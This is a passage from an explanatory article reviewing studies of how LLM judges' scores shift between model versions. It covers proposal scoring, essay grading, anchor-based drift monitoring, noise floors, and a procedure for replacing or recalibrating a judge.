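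The new version's written explanations were specific to each proposal, so it was still responding to their content. When Zhang and Yang asked only for a list of defects, it found an average of 8.75 in proposals known to be flawed and 8.0 in sound ones, whereas its predecessor had listed more in the sound ones. The new version was apparently a little better at finding flaws, but its scores no longer reflected the flaws it found.

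Changing the sampling temperature made no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread, but the new version's scores still varied at least 42% less than the old version's. The same two versions also scored 48 pieces of Python code, half of which had bugs. The new version scored the code much more leniently than the old one but distinguished correct from buggy code almost as well. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model, prompt and material, and a test on code would not have revealed it.

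### Does the new version simply know more?

A new judge might score a proposal differently because it has information that the old one lacked. If so, giving both versions the missing information should bring their scores together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding the same packet of facts about each proposal to both versions' prompts. As a control, they used packets of general statements about the research field.

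The facts narrowed the gap between versions by only 0.06 standard deviations, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 or more. The control packets narrowed the gap by 0.11 to 0.17, so any effect of the real packets probably came from their format.

Supplying basic facts therefore doesn't restore the old scores, but the judges could still differ in expertise. The packets deliberately left out evaluation and covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had identified. Notes listing likely defects covered about 29% and narrowed the gap for Qwen, but not for Mistral in a follow-up test.

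Judging by their explanations, the old and new versions often seem to have noticed different things. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the two versions' explanations wherever a score had moved by at least a point. The explanations had the same substance in 46% of these cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Most of the large changes for Gemma and Mistral therefore came with a different list of defects, not just a new weighting of the same assessments. This evidence is tentative, because a single language model made the comparisons and nobody calibrated it against human coders.

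Some of the newer version's added knowledge may be recognition of the test papers. Qwen 3.6 could name the original paper behind 29% of the proposals, compared with 12% for its predecessor. The gap between versions was larger on the papers it recognised, although these were also older and better. Later models can come to recognise a fixed test set taken from public sources.

### Five version changes on student essays

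In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) applied methods that examination boards use to check human markers. Twelve judges from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each judge scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data.

The judges had similar correlations with the human scores, the usual measure, all between 0.47 and 0.56. But correlation doesn't measure how lenient or harsh a judge is. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below, a range of 219 points.

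The panel included five pairs of older and newer versions of the same judge. The last column below gives the root-mean-square error against the human scores, which includes errors in both the average score and the score differences between essays.

| Change of judge | Shift in average | Correlation with human scores | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 186 to 170 |
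| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 170 to 243 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 204 to 216 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 216 to 165 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 183 to 165 |

All five shifts in score were larger than chance would explain. Correlation stayed level or rose slightly each time, so the new versions ranked the essays about as well as the old versions did. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at ranking essays but much worse at deciding who passes. The human scores are an imperfect reference because they came from essay-correction websites, with no record of who marked each essay.

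Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which a new version becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with people stays the same. The prediction failed because agreement changed in four of the five cases. The measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and, unlike correlation, changes with a shift in the average score.

A much smaller check would have caught most of the shifts. After the main study, Sunkavalli simulated a monitor that scores the same 20 essays with both versions and tests whether the average difference is zero. It detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The fifth, a 19-point shift between Opus versions, needed about 100 essays. Even if the differences for single essays have a standard deviation of 47 points, the low end of what Sunkavalli found, their average over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5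 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

Recalibration helped, but only partly. Without it, at a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays would have passed on their human scores but failed on the original Nova Lite's. Adjusting the model's average score using 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% of essays now passed on the model's scores despite failing on their human ones.

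### Is a larger judge a safer upgrade than a newer one?

Yang and colleagues compared upgrading a judge by size, through four Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, with upgrading it by release, through four successive models from the company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately tricky pairs) | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.5% | 68.8% |
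| PandaLM (general comparisons) | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict (technical answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Of all the steps on both paths, only the one from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No MiniMax release was reliably better or worse than the one before it, and their accuracies never differed by more than 2.2 points.

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that the MiniMax judges were consistent. M2.7 was right on 85.7% of PandaLM pairs. Even if the previous release was nearly as accurate, the two could have disagreed on close to 30% of the pairs if they made their errors on different ones. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and whether it changed significantly, but not how many verdicts changed.

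Stronger judges were less affected by irrelevant features. Swapping the order of two LLMBar answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of the MiniMax judges'. A measure of bias towards answers padded with generic text fell from 0.547 to about 0.13. The remaining order effect can still spoil a comparison between versions, because more than a tenth of the verdicts may change if the old and new judges see each pair in opposite orders.

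Having each judge vote several times on the same pair and taking the majority hardly helped, because the errors were highly correlated. The correlations were 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges on LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. Five votes raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's score from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The same correlations give a rough noise floor. If a judge is right on a share p of its votes and its errors have correlation ρ, two votes on the same pair differ with probability

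2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ρ).

The chance that two votes differ is largest when p is one half. Two votes by the same Qwen3 judge therefore differed on at most 3% of pairs, and two by the same MiniMax judge on at most about 17%. If 10% of verdicts changed between versions, that would be clear drift for a Qwen3 judge but might be ordinary variation for a MiniMax judge.

### What happens with trained judges?

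Fewer studies examine judges trained for preference or correctness. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and found that these judges did worse on mathematics answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the newer answers mostly still judged the older ones well. Retraining on current answers therefore need not greatly reduce accuracy on earlier ones.

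*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how chat models were repeatedly improved in a live product, has rare data on successive versions of a trained reward model. Each version became more accurate on the batch of comparisons newly added to its training, while accuracy on earlier batches changed little. The developers attribute this to keeping the annotators' instructions nearly constant. The result is encouraging for consistency, but it measures accuracy, not whether individual verdicts stayed the same.

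### Did the judge change, or the thing it judges?

In daily use, the answers being judged change over time. If a company uses an LLM judge to monitor its chatbot and the average score falls, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two using anchors, which are old answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor after every few new answers. Changes to the chatbot can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores for them changes, the judge must have changed.

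Anyone who keeps checking the gap with a test that has a 5% error rate will eventually get a false alarm. When Li applied an ordinary test to the latest scores after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's method instead treats each new anchor score as a bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1. If the judge is the same as before, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. With five scoring criteria and two possible directions of change, the method tracks ten stakes at once, so the probability that any of them raises a false alarm by reaching 100 is at most 10%. If the judge has changed and each anchor multiplies one stake by 1.05, that stake passes 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 answers at one anchor for every five answers.

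A separate monitor checks the chatbot's scores for a decline. If only that monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the decline to the chatbot. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either before the monitor's or within a set number of answers after it, the method attributes the decline to the judge.

Li tested this on human-rated chatbot answers and on summaries, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through. The method detected the new judge in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed the change to the system that wrote the text. But the other monitor was unlikely to raise a false alarm in this test, because it reacts only to falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. With a waiting period of 300 answers, the method attributed the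 change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

These results required 200 anchors and a new anchor score after every fifth answer. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 answers, the method detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of runs. When Li simulated a large shift toward harsher scoring with the same reduced settings, the method wrongly attributed the shift to the chatbot in 48 of 60 runs, because the other monitor raised an alarm long before the anchor monitor did.

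The method tracks the average gap on each criterion, so it could miss a judge that reorders answers without moving the average much, as Gemma did. It pools all topics, so a change in only one is harder to detect. If the chatbot and the judge change together, the method reports only the judge's change, and the developer then has to recheck the chatbot.

### How to replace a judge

These studies support much the same procedure.

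1. Choose fixed anchors from the kind of material that the judge will score, including some known to be good and some known to be bad. Zhang and Yang found that about 24 were enough when the new judge worked properly, provided that the set included both kinds.
2. Score them several times with the old version and store the full replies. This can't wait, because providers withdraw models. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 midway through the study.
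3. Score them several times with the new version, keeping the prompt and the order of the answers the same.
4. Withhold the new judge, rescore the old material or recalibrate, depending on whether the judge has lost resolution, changed the order by more than the noise floor or only moved the level.

Stored scores should be labeled with the judge version that produced them. In one small case from *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, the same eight outputs averaged 0, 8 and 10 out of 10 under three successive versions of a judge.

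The choice between rescoring and recalibrating is less clear in practice than in the procedure. Zhang and Yang tried their thresholds on a new pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and concluded that recalibration was the right response, but they applied only the checks for lost resolution and changed decisions. The τ between the two versions on the anchors was 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that the versions reached against themselves, so under the check on order they would have had to rescore. The same is true of Qwen, which they describe as mainly a change of level. Every pair for which they measured a noise floor fell below it. A developer who follows the rule strictly may therefore seldom get to recalibrate, and recalibrating anyway will probably leave some verdicts changed.

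Anchors can also give a wrong estimate of the size of a change. GPT-5.5 reversed 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions on the 48 anchors but 33% on the 220 other proposals, and recalibration reduced the 33% only to 19%. For Gemma, the average shifted less than the anchors indicated. A larger sample is worthwhile when a result is close to a threshold.

For a trained reward model, the noise floor has to come from retraining the old recipe with several seeds, not from repeated scoring.

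Human labels on the anchors can also go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. Voters wrote their own prompts, so the answers varied, but the rise remained after the researchers controlled for prompt type. It also appeared among returning voters.

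People's choices between the two answers were steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, even as voters rejected both answers more often. Comparisons therefore make more stable anchors than ratings. If a developer needs ratings, people can re-rate some of the old anchors alongside the new material. Chen and colleagues did something similar, using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month. Subtracting that estimate reduced the average monthly rise for individual models from 1.40 points to 0.19.
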